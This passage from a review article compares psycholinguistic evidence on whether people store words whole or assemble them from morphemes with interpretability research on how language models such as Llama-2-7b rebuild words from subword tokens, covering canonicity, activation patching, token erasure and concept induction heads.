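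The main result is stronger, but it shows only the net effect, because "Sicherkeit" is both unfamiliar and ungrammatical, which should push the response in opposite directions. The larger response to real words suggests that familiarity had the greater effect, but listeners may also have combined the parts. The experiment also tested only two real words, both fairly common, and Hanna and Pulvermüller accept that listeners might assemble rare ones. They suspect that their findings differ from most of the literature because earlier studies mostly used print.

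A Finnish study that used the same method found the storage pattern for derived words and the combination pattern for inflected ones, which suggests that the type of word structure affects whether people store a word whole. A study of English, also using this method, found the storage pattern for "heat up" compared with the odd "cool up". "Heat up" is two words, and other words can come between them.

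### Phrases that people could easily assemble

Arnon and Snider (2010), in *More than words*, applied the frequency test to four-word phrases such as "don't have to worry". People processed the more common phrases faster, and the frequencies of the individual words and shorter sequences within each phrase could not explain the difference. The reasoning is the same as for "sadness" and "boldness", except that the parts are words and the whole is a phrase. The effect held for phrases of low, medium and high frequency, with no sign of a threshold above which a phrase becomes a unit.

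Carrol and Conklin (2020), in *Is all formulaic language created equal*, list similar advantages for phrasal verbs, pairs with a customary order (such as "fish and chips") and other frequent word sequences. They ask whether frequency alone explains these advantages or whether each type of phrase has another property that helps. Idioms such as "to lose one's head" do have another property, an unpredictable meaning that people must memorize. "Don't have to worry" doesn't need its own entry in memory, because anyone who knows the words and the grammar can understand it.

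Frequency effects for phrases create a dilemma for full listing. If a frequency effect proves that an entry exists, the mental lexicon must list vast numbers of ordinary word sequences, and the word loses its special status. If people can remember how often words occur together without storing the phrase, they might do the same with "sad" and "-ness", and the frequency effect for "sadness" would not prove that the word has an entry. Arnon and Snider describe people as storing frequency information about phrases, which is compatible with either reading.

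The answer depends partly on what "stored" means. In a chapter of *Word Knowledge and Word Usage*, edited by Pirrelli, Plag and Dressler (2020), Antonio Fábregas and Martina Penke call a form stored if it is listed in memory as a unit, with or without internal structure, and computed if some operation produces it from other units. A stored form can therefore still contain separate words or morphemes. They also describe a 1973 theory by the linguist Morris Halle in which rules build words from morphemes and a dictionary then lists the finished words, so the same word is both assembled and stored. In this theory, speakers usually take a word from the dictionary and need the rules only for unfamiliar or new ones.

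### Two routes, or more

Dual-route models of reading also allow both storage and assembly. In an early version, people assemble regular forms such as "worked" by rule and retrieve irregular ones such as "fell" from memory. Surface frequency should then matter for irregular forms but not for regular ones, and some early studies found this. Feldman and Milin consider this prediction refuted by the analyses of Baayen, Wurm and Aycock, in which frequency helped equally with both. They also cite a priming study in which "drawn" behaved like the regular "guided" and unlike "fell". "Drawn" is irregular, but like "guided" it contains its whole base verb, so similarity to the base seems to matter more than whether a rule applies.

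In another version, by Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani, readers use the whole word if they know the combination and fall back on its parts if it is new or very rare. In Robert Schreuder and Harald Baayen's 1995 model, the whole-word route and the parts route instead work on the same word at once. The parts route has three steps: finding the morphemes, checking that they can combine (licensing) and working out the meaning of the result (composition).

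Experiments with invented words support the order of the last two steps. Manouilidou and colleagues describe work in Greek that used two kinds of invented words. Words resembling "glass-er" break a grammatical rule, because the suffix needs a verb. Words resembling "differ-er" contain a verb but violate meaning, because it is the wrong kind of verb. People rejected words like "glass-er" faster and more accurately. In brain recordings, the grammatical violations produced more activity at 200–300 ms and the violations of meaning at 425–500 ms.

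Victor Kuperman and colleagues went further with a multiple-route model, in which readers use information about letters, morphemes, whole words and related words together, as soon as each becomes available. Each route can contribute to recognising the word, so the routes no longer have to race. According to Feldman and Milin, this group also found that surface frequency matters more when an uninformative prefix comes before an informative stem than when the stem comes first. Reading "re-" first narrows down the word much less than reading "teach" first.

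Several properties affect which route helps most:

- **Frequency.** The more often people meet a word, the more useful its whole form becomes. This fits the finding that a common base helps with rare complex words and can hinder with common ones.
- **Transparency.** The parts of "allowable" give its meaning, while those of "allowance" don't, so readers need to know something about "allowance" as a whole.
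- **Productivity.** A suffix is productive if people freely make new words with it, as they do with "-ness". In Dutch, Giraudo and Dal Maso report, base frequency affected recognition only for words with very productive suffixes, and a study of English found the same interaction.
- **Length.** The eye sees only a few letters sharply at a time. A short compound can fit into one glance, but the first part of a long one comes into focus before the rest, which should favour the parts.

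Whether people store a word whole may also depend on their experience with the language. Some researchers argue that native speakers assemble regular forms such as "worked" from their parts, while second-language speakers store them whole. Their evidence is that "worked" primes WORK as strongly as "work" itself does in native speakers but not in second-language speakers. Feldman and Milin point out that these studies typically don't report a statistically significant difference in this pattern between the groups, which the argument requires.

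If these models are right, no single unit is correct for a whole language. The best unit may be the word for "sadness" but the morpheme for a rare "-ness" noun, and a reader may use both at once. Some language models likewise seem to have separate routes for copying tokens and copying whole words.

### Frequency effects without stored words

The models so far differ in which units they assume memory contains. Learning-based models suggest that memory may not need to contain words or morphemes at all. In naive discriminative learning, developed by Baayen, Petar Milin and others, a network learns to predict meanings directly from short letter sequences. Feldman and Milin explain that its inputs are pairs or triples of letters and its outputs are "lexemes", such as a single RUN for "run", "runs", "running" and "ran". The model has no level in between where it cuts a word into morphemes or matches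 it to a stored form.

Each time the model meets a word, it adjusts the weights that connect the letter sequences in it to the lexemes. The rule comes from research on animal learning by Rescorla and Wagner, and in simplified form it is

change in weight = learning rate × (target − sum of the weights from all sequences present)

The target is 1 for a lexeme that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, all weights start at 0 and each word has just two letter triples. After the model reads "work", the weights from "wor" and "ork" to WORK are both 0.1. It then reads "word", which contains "wor" but doesn't mean WORK, so the weight from "wor" to WORK falls to 0.09. The weight from "ork" stays at 0.1, which makes it the better cue. The two weights now add up to a support of 0.19 for WORK, and reading "work" again raises this to about 0.35.

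The model therefore responds more strongly to words it has seen more often, even though it has no entry for the letters "work" and doesn't count how often they occur. Feldman and Milin conclude that a frequency effect for a unit isn't enough to show that the mind represents that unit. Frequency effects for "sadness" and "don't have to worry" are therefore weaker evidence that people store them whole. Language models also learn by adjusting weights, so one that handles frequent words better than rare ones need not contain a separate unit for each frequent word.

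People also tend to recognise a word faster if many complex words share its stem. One database lists 64 such words for "work", including "worker" and "network", but only one for "sit". The advantage holds even when the word itself is simple, and it remains after controlling for surface frequency. An isolated entry for "work" couldn't produce this effect. Both a learning network and the family units of Giraudo and Grainger could, so the effect isn't evidence for one over the other.

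The model's designers still had to choose units, with letter triples as inputs and lexemes as outputs, and a lexeme is a fairly traditional unit of meaning. Feldman and Milin regard these units as practical conveniences for building the model. That is fair as a statement of the theory, but it doesn't settle how much the results depend on them. The example also shows only that a frequency effect can arise without stored word forms, and people might store them anyway.

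### Words with several possible structures

In *From Lexicon to Flexicon*, Libben (2022) argues that words have parts but no single fixed division into them. He proposes that a word exists in a "lexical superstate", a metaphor from quantum physics for a set of possible structures from which each act of reading, speaking or writing selects one. For "keyboard", the possibilities include the whole word, the ordinary words "key" and "board", and special versions of "key" and "board" that people develop through using compounds.

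Special versions of a word part exist because the part can acquire its own meaning in a particular position. The "-board" of "surfboard", "snowboard" and "wakeboard" means something to ride on, and the "-board" of "chipboard" and "pressboard" means a building material. Neither is quite the same as the separate word "board". People also differ in which versions they have. Libben expects the "-board" of "whiteboard" to dominate for a university teacher and that of "chipboard" for a builder. On this view, a list of English morphemes would not match the units in any particular person's mind.

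Libben tested the idea with invented compounds that can be divided in two ways, such as "clampeel" ("clam" + "peel" or "clamp" + "eel"). People saw each word emerge gradually on a screen and typed it once they recognised it. People usually slow down at the start of a compound's second part when typing, and they did so for unambiguous inventions such as "floataxe". For words like "clampeel", the delay was smaller, and it was the same at both possible boundaries, before and after the "p". Libben concludes that "clampeel" has possible structures but no actual one.

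The typing times could have a less radical explanation. If people read "clam-peel" half the time and "clamp-eel" the other half, the averages would also show two equal and smaller delays, even though each reading had one definite structure. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether a person slows down at both boundaries in a single trial. Even if the less radical explanation is right, the letters don't determine the unit, because people divide the same string differently on different occasions.

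## Do language models rebuild words from tokens?

A tokenizer may split "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and researchers need experiments to find out what a model does with these pieces. Most current models process text from left to right, so the vector at "pat" never receives information from "rolling". The model can therefore combine the pieces into a whole word only at the last token or later, and researchers look for this process, called detokenization, mainly at the last token.

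Each layer of a transformer has two parts that could rebuild words from tokens. One is attention, which runs several "heads" in parallel, each with its own weights. The other is a small network called the MLP (or feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

### Can the last token identify the word?

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) began with something like a lexical decision task for Llama-2-7b. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words, keeping first tokens at the beginning and endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then labelled each last-token vector as a word or nonword, based on the four most similar vectors in its training data.

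The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. Its accuracy was only 61% on the second-to-last token of longer words, although those tokens also often occur together. The signal therefore seems to depend on the word being complete. The classifier's mistakes included rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting "nonwith".

A model could tell words from nonwords without identifying which word is present. For a stricter test, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words, such as "cats", into several tokens, such as "ca" + "ts". A standard tokenizer always cuts the same word the same way, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, so these sequences should have been rare in training. The researchers compared the last token's vector with the model's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before any processing. They used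 these instead of the output matrix because they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one.

At layer 15, the original word's embedding was the closest more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, it was the closest in at least one layer. Misspellings such as "develpoment" led to the correctly spelled word less often, about 40% of the time at the best layer.

Words that have no token of their own, such as "unhappiness", need another test because they have no embedding to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector of a word's last token from an intermediate layer and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b repeated the full word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to repeat the full word.

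A vector that merely listed the word's tokens in order might pass the repetition test too. For better evidence, Kaplan and colleagues turned these vectors into new vocabulary entries. On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new entries 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% when each entry was an average of the word's token embeddings. A short training run adjusted the new entries but left the original weights fixed. The combined vector evidently contains useful information that the average of the token embeddings lacks.

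### Canonicity and the two halves of "advanced"

Busigin and Pinter also studied words that exist as single tokens, but they measured how well each particular split works. Their measure, canonicity, compares the vector a model reaches from the pieces with the one it reaches from the intact word:

canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here, a is the vector at the last token of the split word, and b is the vector for the single-token version. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7b, Busigin and Pinter take both vectors from layer 30 of 32, counting from zero, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

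The measure also tracks the model's predictions. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

Llama-2-7b's predictions after "advanced" depend on how the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After "advance" + "d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", which would turn the "d" into "draft" or "diet". The model seems to treat the last letter as the start of a new word, even though this split follows the morpheme boundary and "ad" + "vanced" cuts through the stem.

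Busigin and Pinter give other examples:

| Word | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

"Show" + "n" also fails, despite being split at a morpheme boundary. These words were among those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits, so they don't indicate how often such failures occur. Splitting at a morpheme boundary can also work well. Kaplan and colleagues split words before the suffixes "-ing", "-ion" and "-est", as in "eat" + "ing", and could recover the original word 85% of the time. The last token may matter more than whether the split falls at a morpheme boundary. Busigin and Pinter print both a successful and a failed split for six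 words, and four of the failed splits end in a single letter, which could begin many other words.

### What attention and the MLP each contribute

To find out which part of the network rebuilds a word, Busigin and Pinter matched successful splits with failed ones. Some pairs share their last token. "Po" + "or" produces "poor" (canonicity 0.91), but "err" + "or" doesn't produce "error" (0.48). The vector at "or" starts the same in both, so any later difference must come from information that attention brings from the first token.

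Other pairs share their first token. "Folder" and "food" both begin with "fo", but only the split version of "folder" succeeds (0.94 against 0.51). Attention can carry nearly the same information to the second token in both words, so the difference in outcome must depend mainly on how the network processes that token. Busigin and Pinter collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

They then used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. For example, they ran the model on "po" + "or", saved the output of one component at "or", and substituted it into the run on "err" + "or". If that component carries the information that matters, the second run should move towards "poor". They report the share of the distance it covers:

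gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term is the similarity to the vector for the intact "poor". The averages are 0.44 before patching, 0.69 after it and 0.91 in the successful run, which gives (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 0.25 / 0.47, or 53%.

That 53% is the effect of patching the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer) in pairs that share their last token. No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. The effect is much stronger within words than between them. On a comparable measure, it was 50.8% for split words and 6.2% for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

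In pairs that share their first token, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current token. Neither patch fully restores the word. The attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits.

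Three of the layer's 32 attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%. Their output bears little resemblance to the finished word. Its average cosine similarity to the direction of the word's embedding is only 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe this output as a small nudge towards the word.

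Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, explain how a head can pick out the right earlier token. They studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and they split this score into six terms, some depending on the tokens and others on their positions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the term that compares two tokens is

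token match = e₁ · W · e₂

where e₁ is the embedding of the current token, e₂ is that of an earlier token and W contains the head's learned weights. Kamoda and colleagues could therefore calculate the match for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", head 7 gives its highest score to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", which would make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", its top choices include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the same machinery can link the words of a name.

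Across the vocabulary, head 7's scores identify tokens that often occur together in web text with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The position terms favour nearby tokens, so the head is more likely to find a piece of the same word. But the analysis can't explain how the model avoids merging neighbouring tokens that are already complete words, which Kamoda and colleagues leave for future work.

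### Longer words and other models

In Llama-2-7b, the vector at the last token of a two-token word contains enough information by layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. Three-token words reach this level by layer 5, and six-token words by layer 6. Longer words need few extra layers because the middle tokens help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle tokens with those from a failed run, canonicity at the last token fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

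They found the same division of labour between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers varied with positional encoding, the method a model uses to track token order. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention scores depend directly on the distance between two tokens.

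| Positional encoding | Models | Layer at which 80% of the gap closes, two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (penalises distance) | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can find the previous token in one step, while a head that receives absolute positions must first compute which tokens are adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, but size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the much smaller Pythia-410M also uses rotary encoding and needs only three layers. A cleaner test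 would be to train models that differ only in their position encoding.

These results also help interpret the GPT-2 weight analysis. In two larger versions of GPT-2, the vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, and it takes until layer 7 to reach the 80% threshold. The first layer may encode which tokens belong together well before the model has rebuilt the word.

Early activations can also predict whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the last-token vectors of successful splits, subtracted the average for failed splits, and used the resulting direction as a probe. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures somewhat overstate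 the probe's performance, because it classified only the top and bottom fifths of splits and not the unclear cases in between.

### Rebuilding tokens from single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and gave models text one character at a time. At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the model's input embeddings and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score is the share of the text's usual tokens that appear anywhere among these matches. The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

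| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Accuracy with characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen but loses far more accuracy, so the amount recovered doesn't explain the differences between these models. Timing seems to matter, since Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Yang and colleagues found that stronger early recovery goes with smaller losses within a model family, but they couldn't explain the differences between families.

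To test whether models use the recovered tokens, Yang and colleagues removed each token's direction from the vectors at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they began the removal in early layers, but hardly fell when they began in late ones. They also stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers, which reduced recovery of the tokens. Both results suggest that models need to assemble characters into tokens in early layers to understand the text.

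The evidence for Qwen is less direct. Yang and colleagues detected tokens with the input embeddings but removed directions taken from the output matrix, and the two matrices are different in Qwen2.5-7B. The method's recovery rate also fell with token length, from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those of five or more characters.

The phrase "word recovery" is slightly misleading, because the score counts tokens. If "patrolling" is split into the tokens "pat" and "rolling", for example, a model that recovered both tokens would get full marks, and one that went straight from letters to "patrolling" would get none. The experiment shows that models can rebuild words or parts of words from smaller pieces, but it can't show whether they stop at tokens. The results in English also may not hold in other languages, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization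 across Languages* (2026) found that tolerance for unusual splits varies by language.

### Does the model retrieve a word or compose it?

Kaplan and colleagues believe the model retrieves the word from an "inner lexicon" stored in its MLPs. In their experiment with misspelled words, the correct word could be read from the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. They then took words split like "eat" + "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. This reduced the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs made little difference.

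This result is partly built into the method, because removing the outputs that most resemble "eating" should make "eating" harder to find. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing factual recall. The researchers split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% with no removals, 74% after random removals and 41% after removing the outputs that matched the country's name. The model evidently needs these outputs to use the name, whether or not they come from a stored entry.

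Busigin and Pinter instead argue that the MLP composes the word through a continuous calculation. They scaled the layer 1 MLP's output by different amounts. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed to 0.95 at its normal strength, then fell as they increased the output further. They think looking up a stored entry would have produced a sudden jump or a plateau.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the MLP looked up a stored vector for "poor", multiplying that vector by 0.5 would add half of it to the residual stream, and canonicity would probably still change gradually. The experiment rules out a sharp threshold in the later layers' response to the MLP output, but it doesn't show how the MLP produced that output. A better test would change the MLP's input by gradually replacing the attention signal from "err" with the one from "po", to see whether the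 output switches abruptly from "error" to "poor" or passes through a blend of the two.

The two positions are also closer than their labels suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because several vectors can contribute to a word and more than one layer can store it. Busigin and Pinter's explanation also requires stored knowledge. No general rule derives the meaning of "poor" from "po" and "or", so the model must have learned something specific to that word. The two groups disagree about whether this knowledge forms a separable entry or is spread across weights that also serve other words. Psycholinguists face a similar difficulty with frequency effects, which can come from stored entries or from learned connections.

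The answer may differ between models. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran pieces such as "li" and "mit" through a model separately, added their vectors, and applied a single rotation learned from other words. They checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was "limit". This worked well in Gemma 2 and Aya, even in late layers. In Llama 3 it worked only moderately well at the embedding stage and failed almost immediately after that, unless the model processed both pieces together. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama either combines pieces in a more complicated way or relies more on memorization.

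Simple addition can't be enough when the combination has a meaning of its own. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on research at Google DeepMind, studied how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to a sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that says nothing about someone called Michael Duncan. If a model only added vectors for first names and surnames, any linear score f for "plays basketball" would have to satisfy

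f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

High scores for both real players would then force a high score for at least one of the swapped names, a pattern the MLPs have to break.

The Google DeepMind team first considered whether individual neurons might each detect certain pairs of names and directly supply all the facts about those people. Two results counted against this. Cutting the connections between successive MLP layers reduced performance, so later layers were using the output of earlier ones. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were also mostly different from those that mattered for another.

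The team also proposed that early layers turn each name into a distinctive code and later layers look up facts about it. A strict version of this proposal also failed, because the supposed coding layers already contained information about the sport. A looser version fitted the evidence better, but the team admits it is extremely hard to disprove.

More recent work on names gives some support to the retrieval view. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the best candidates were in the first six layers. Reversing the activation of the "Obama" neuron cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to about 12% of its normal level but barely affected its recall of facts about Trump. The method had a selective effect for 131 of 200 popular entities.

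Yona and colleagues also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron there. On questions the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The same neurons usually responded to misspellings, abbreviations and translations of a name, as expected if they represent the person rather than particular tokens. These neurons are close to separable entries, though the effects were weaker in other model families. The result seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind finding that different facts about Jordan depend on different neurons, but the conflict may not be real because the two projects used different methods.

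A similar experiment on ordinary words would help settle the dispute. If "poor" has its own entry, disabling a few neurons should remove it and leave "error", "pool" and "poverty" intact. If the same weights compose many words, the damage should spread to words with similar spellings or meanings. Made-up words would also test this, because a model can't retrieve an entry it never had the chance to learn. The parts of those words would have to give their meaning, which raises the separate question of whether models can apply affixes to new stems.

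Busigin and Pinter's method can't show whether models rebuild the words that token-based readouts handle worst. Canonicity compares a split word with its single-token version, so it covers "poor" cut into "po" and "or" but not "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b always receives as four tokens. Even for "poor", a low score could mean that the model represents the word in a different but usable way. Studying naturally split words requires evidence that doesn't depend on a single-token reference vector, such as the tendency of a word's last token to lose information about the tokens before it.

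## Which token sequences does a model treat as one unit?

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues found a sign that a model has combined several tokens into one unit. Earlier research had shown that models gather facts about a name at its last token, such as the "le" that ends "The Space Needle". Feucht and colleagues were testing whether the vector at this token also records the tokens before it, so that the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would contain some trace of "Star". They found that the trace fades rapidly in the early layers, an effect they call token erasure.

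### Measuring erasure with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one kind of information from a model's internal vectors. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each of five targets: the current token, the three tokens before it and the next one. If a probe can predict "Star" from the vector at "Wars", the vector contains that information in an easily accessible form.

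The probes were tested on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of the subject's name, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify both that token and the ones before it. Their accuracy did not drop suddenly at other tokens. The same sudden drop occurred at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and Llama-3-8b gave similar results.

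The drop was much weaker on the first and middle tokens of names, where the probes should also have failed if they had just seen too few names in training. At names that consist of one token, the probes could still identify the preceding token nearly 100% of the time. This is expected if erasure comes from merging tokens, since a single token has nothing to merge with.

"Erasure" is a strong word for this result, because a linear probe detects only linearly encoded information and the vector may still hold the tokens in another form. In "northeastern", the vectors at "n", "ort" and "he" also remain available to later layers through attention, even if the vector at "astern" no longer encodes those tokens.

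### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned this effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. For each position in the sequence, they measure how far the probability of the correct answer drops between layers 1 and 9 when the probes look back one token and two tokens. They also measure this drop for the last token's own identity. For a sequence of n tokens, the score is

erasure score = (own drop + drops inside the sequence − drops outside it) / (1 + 2n)

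The subtraction penalises a sequence that starts too late. The following invented numbers show the calculation for "patrolling" in "they were patrolling".

| Vector at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| rolling | pat | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| rolling | were | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| pat | were | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
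| pat | they | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The total is 1.80, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.36. "Rolling" alone would score 0, because the loss of "pat" would count against it. "Were patrolling" would score about 0.23 if the two extra drops at "were" are zero.

To divide a document into units, an algorithm scores every possible sequence, accepts the highest-scoring one, and then keeps accepting the next highest that doesn't overlap with any already chosen. In a Wikipedia passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the algorithm picked out "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "low bass" (0.42), but left "compositions" and "hesitations" split into smaller units.

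A high score measures more than erasure because the formula also adds points when the tokens before a sequence become easier to recover, as the last two rows of the table show. The two-token word "storm" scored 0.716 in Llama-2-7b, which requires a total of 3.58. The two drops inside the word can contribute at most 2, so at least 1.58 must come from better recovery of the preceding text.

### What the score recovered and what it missed

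Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept every multi-token sequence it selected more than once. This gave 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b. These sequences are candidates for each model's implicit vocabulary, the multi-token items it treats as units. The counts would change with a different sample of text.

The list for Llama-2-7b includes "intermittently", "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". For Llama-3-8b, the method found more phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", as well as commands from LaTeX, a typesetting language. Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary as Llama-2-7b, so it splits fewer words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its implicit vocabulary consists of larger pieces. But both lists also contain fragments, such as "Enn State", which is presumably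 most of "Penn State", and "an unincorpor", which breaks off in the middle of a word.

No one has a list of a model's true units, so Feucht and colleagues compared the sequences the method recovered with multi-token words and with names that a standard language-processing program identified. For Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, 30.6% of the recovered sequences were words and 14.3% were names, for a precision of 44.9%. Recall, the share of all such words or names that the method found, was only 1.6% for each group. For Llama-3-8b, precision was 5% and recall was at most about 0.1%.

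Precision is low partly because the scoring counts plausible units such as "gold medalists" as errors. The low recall is even weaker evidence about which sequences are units. A word that occurred only once in the 500 articles could never qualify, and a word could be excluded because it overlapped with a higher-scoring neighbour. Recall also depends on the arbitrary choice of layer 9. It fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% when Feucht and colleagues measured the drop to layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead.

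The probes give a better reason to distrust the recall figure. They detected erasure across multi-token words in Llama-3-8b, yet the scoring algorithm recovered almost none of those words. Much of the signal must therefore be lost in going from the average effect to decisions about individual words. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test also found far more whole words in Llama-2-7b. A model could also represent a word well without discarding information about its tokens, and the erasure score would miss that word.

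The model knew facts about every name in the probe tests. Feucht and colleagues left open whether the name of a made-up town or an obscure person would produce erasure. If only familiar sequences produce it, the score could indicate which words a model knows.

### A test based on meaning

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested multi-token words without relying on erasure. It checked whether two models' vectors predicted human ratings of relatedness for 6,607 word pairs. The table gives each model's rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

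| Vectors compared | Single-token pairs | Multi-token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.63 and 0.62 | 0.15 and 0.06 |
| Last token, layers 5–6 | At most 0.06 higher | 0.59 and 0.51 |

The embeddings of a split word's pieces contain little information about the word's meaning, but a few layers later the vector at its last piece predicts human judgements almost as well as an unsplit word's vector does. This is strong evidence that models build usable representations of words that have no token of their own, which Busigin and Pinter could not test. The evidence concerns words in general, whereas the erasure score is meant to assess individual words.

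The same work found that reversing a word's tokens produced a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the original. Order evidently matters, but reversing the tokens also puts a different one last, which would change the vector even if the model did not combine them.

Methods that use a model to identify its own units can also pick up unrelated behavior. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) used traces of detokenization to choose new tokens to add to a model's vocabulary. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the traces for nearly half of the Gujarati words contained "thinking tokens" at some layer. These tokens came from the model's tendency to reason before it answers, and the researchers believe they made the new vocabulary items less meaningful.

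### Copying by token and copying by word

If a model treats a word as a unit, it should be able to move the whole word at once. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) looks for this in how models copy text. Researchers already knew about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "waxwing" appears early in a text as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just read "w" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely to come next. Copying one token at a time can't easily explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the two have different numbers of tokens.

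To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues built prompts from random tokens and a name:

1. The first prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by, say, "waxwing". After a line break, it repeats the random tokens and then the "w".
2. The second prompt is the same except that different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so the model has nothing to copy.
3. The researchers take one head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the second.
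4. They measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce "ax" after the "w".

"Ax" is two tokens ahead of the place where the researchers intervened, so a head that raises its probability must carry more than the next token, and may carry the whole word. A head's concept copying score is the average increase in this probability over 1,024 names. For the token copying score, the researchers replace the name with random tokens and measure the token immediately after the intervention. They call the heads with the highest concept copying scores concept induction heads, and those with the highest token copying scores token induction heads.

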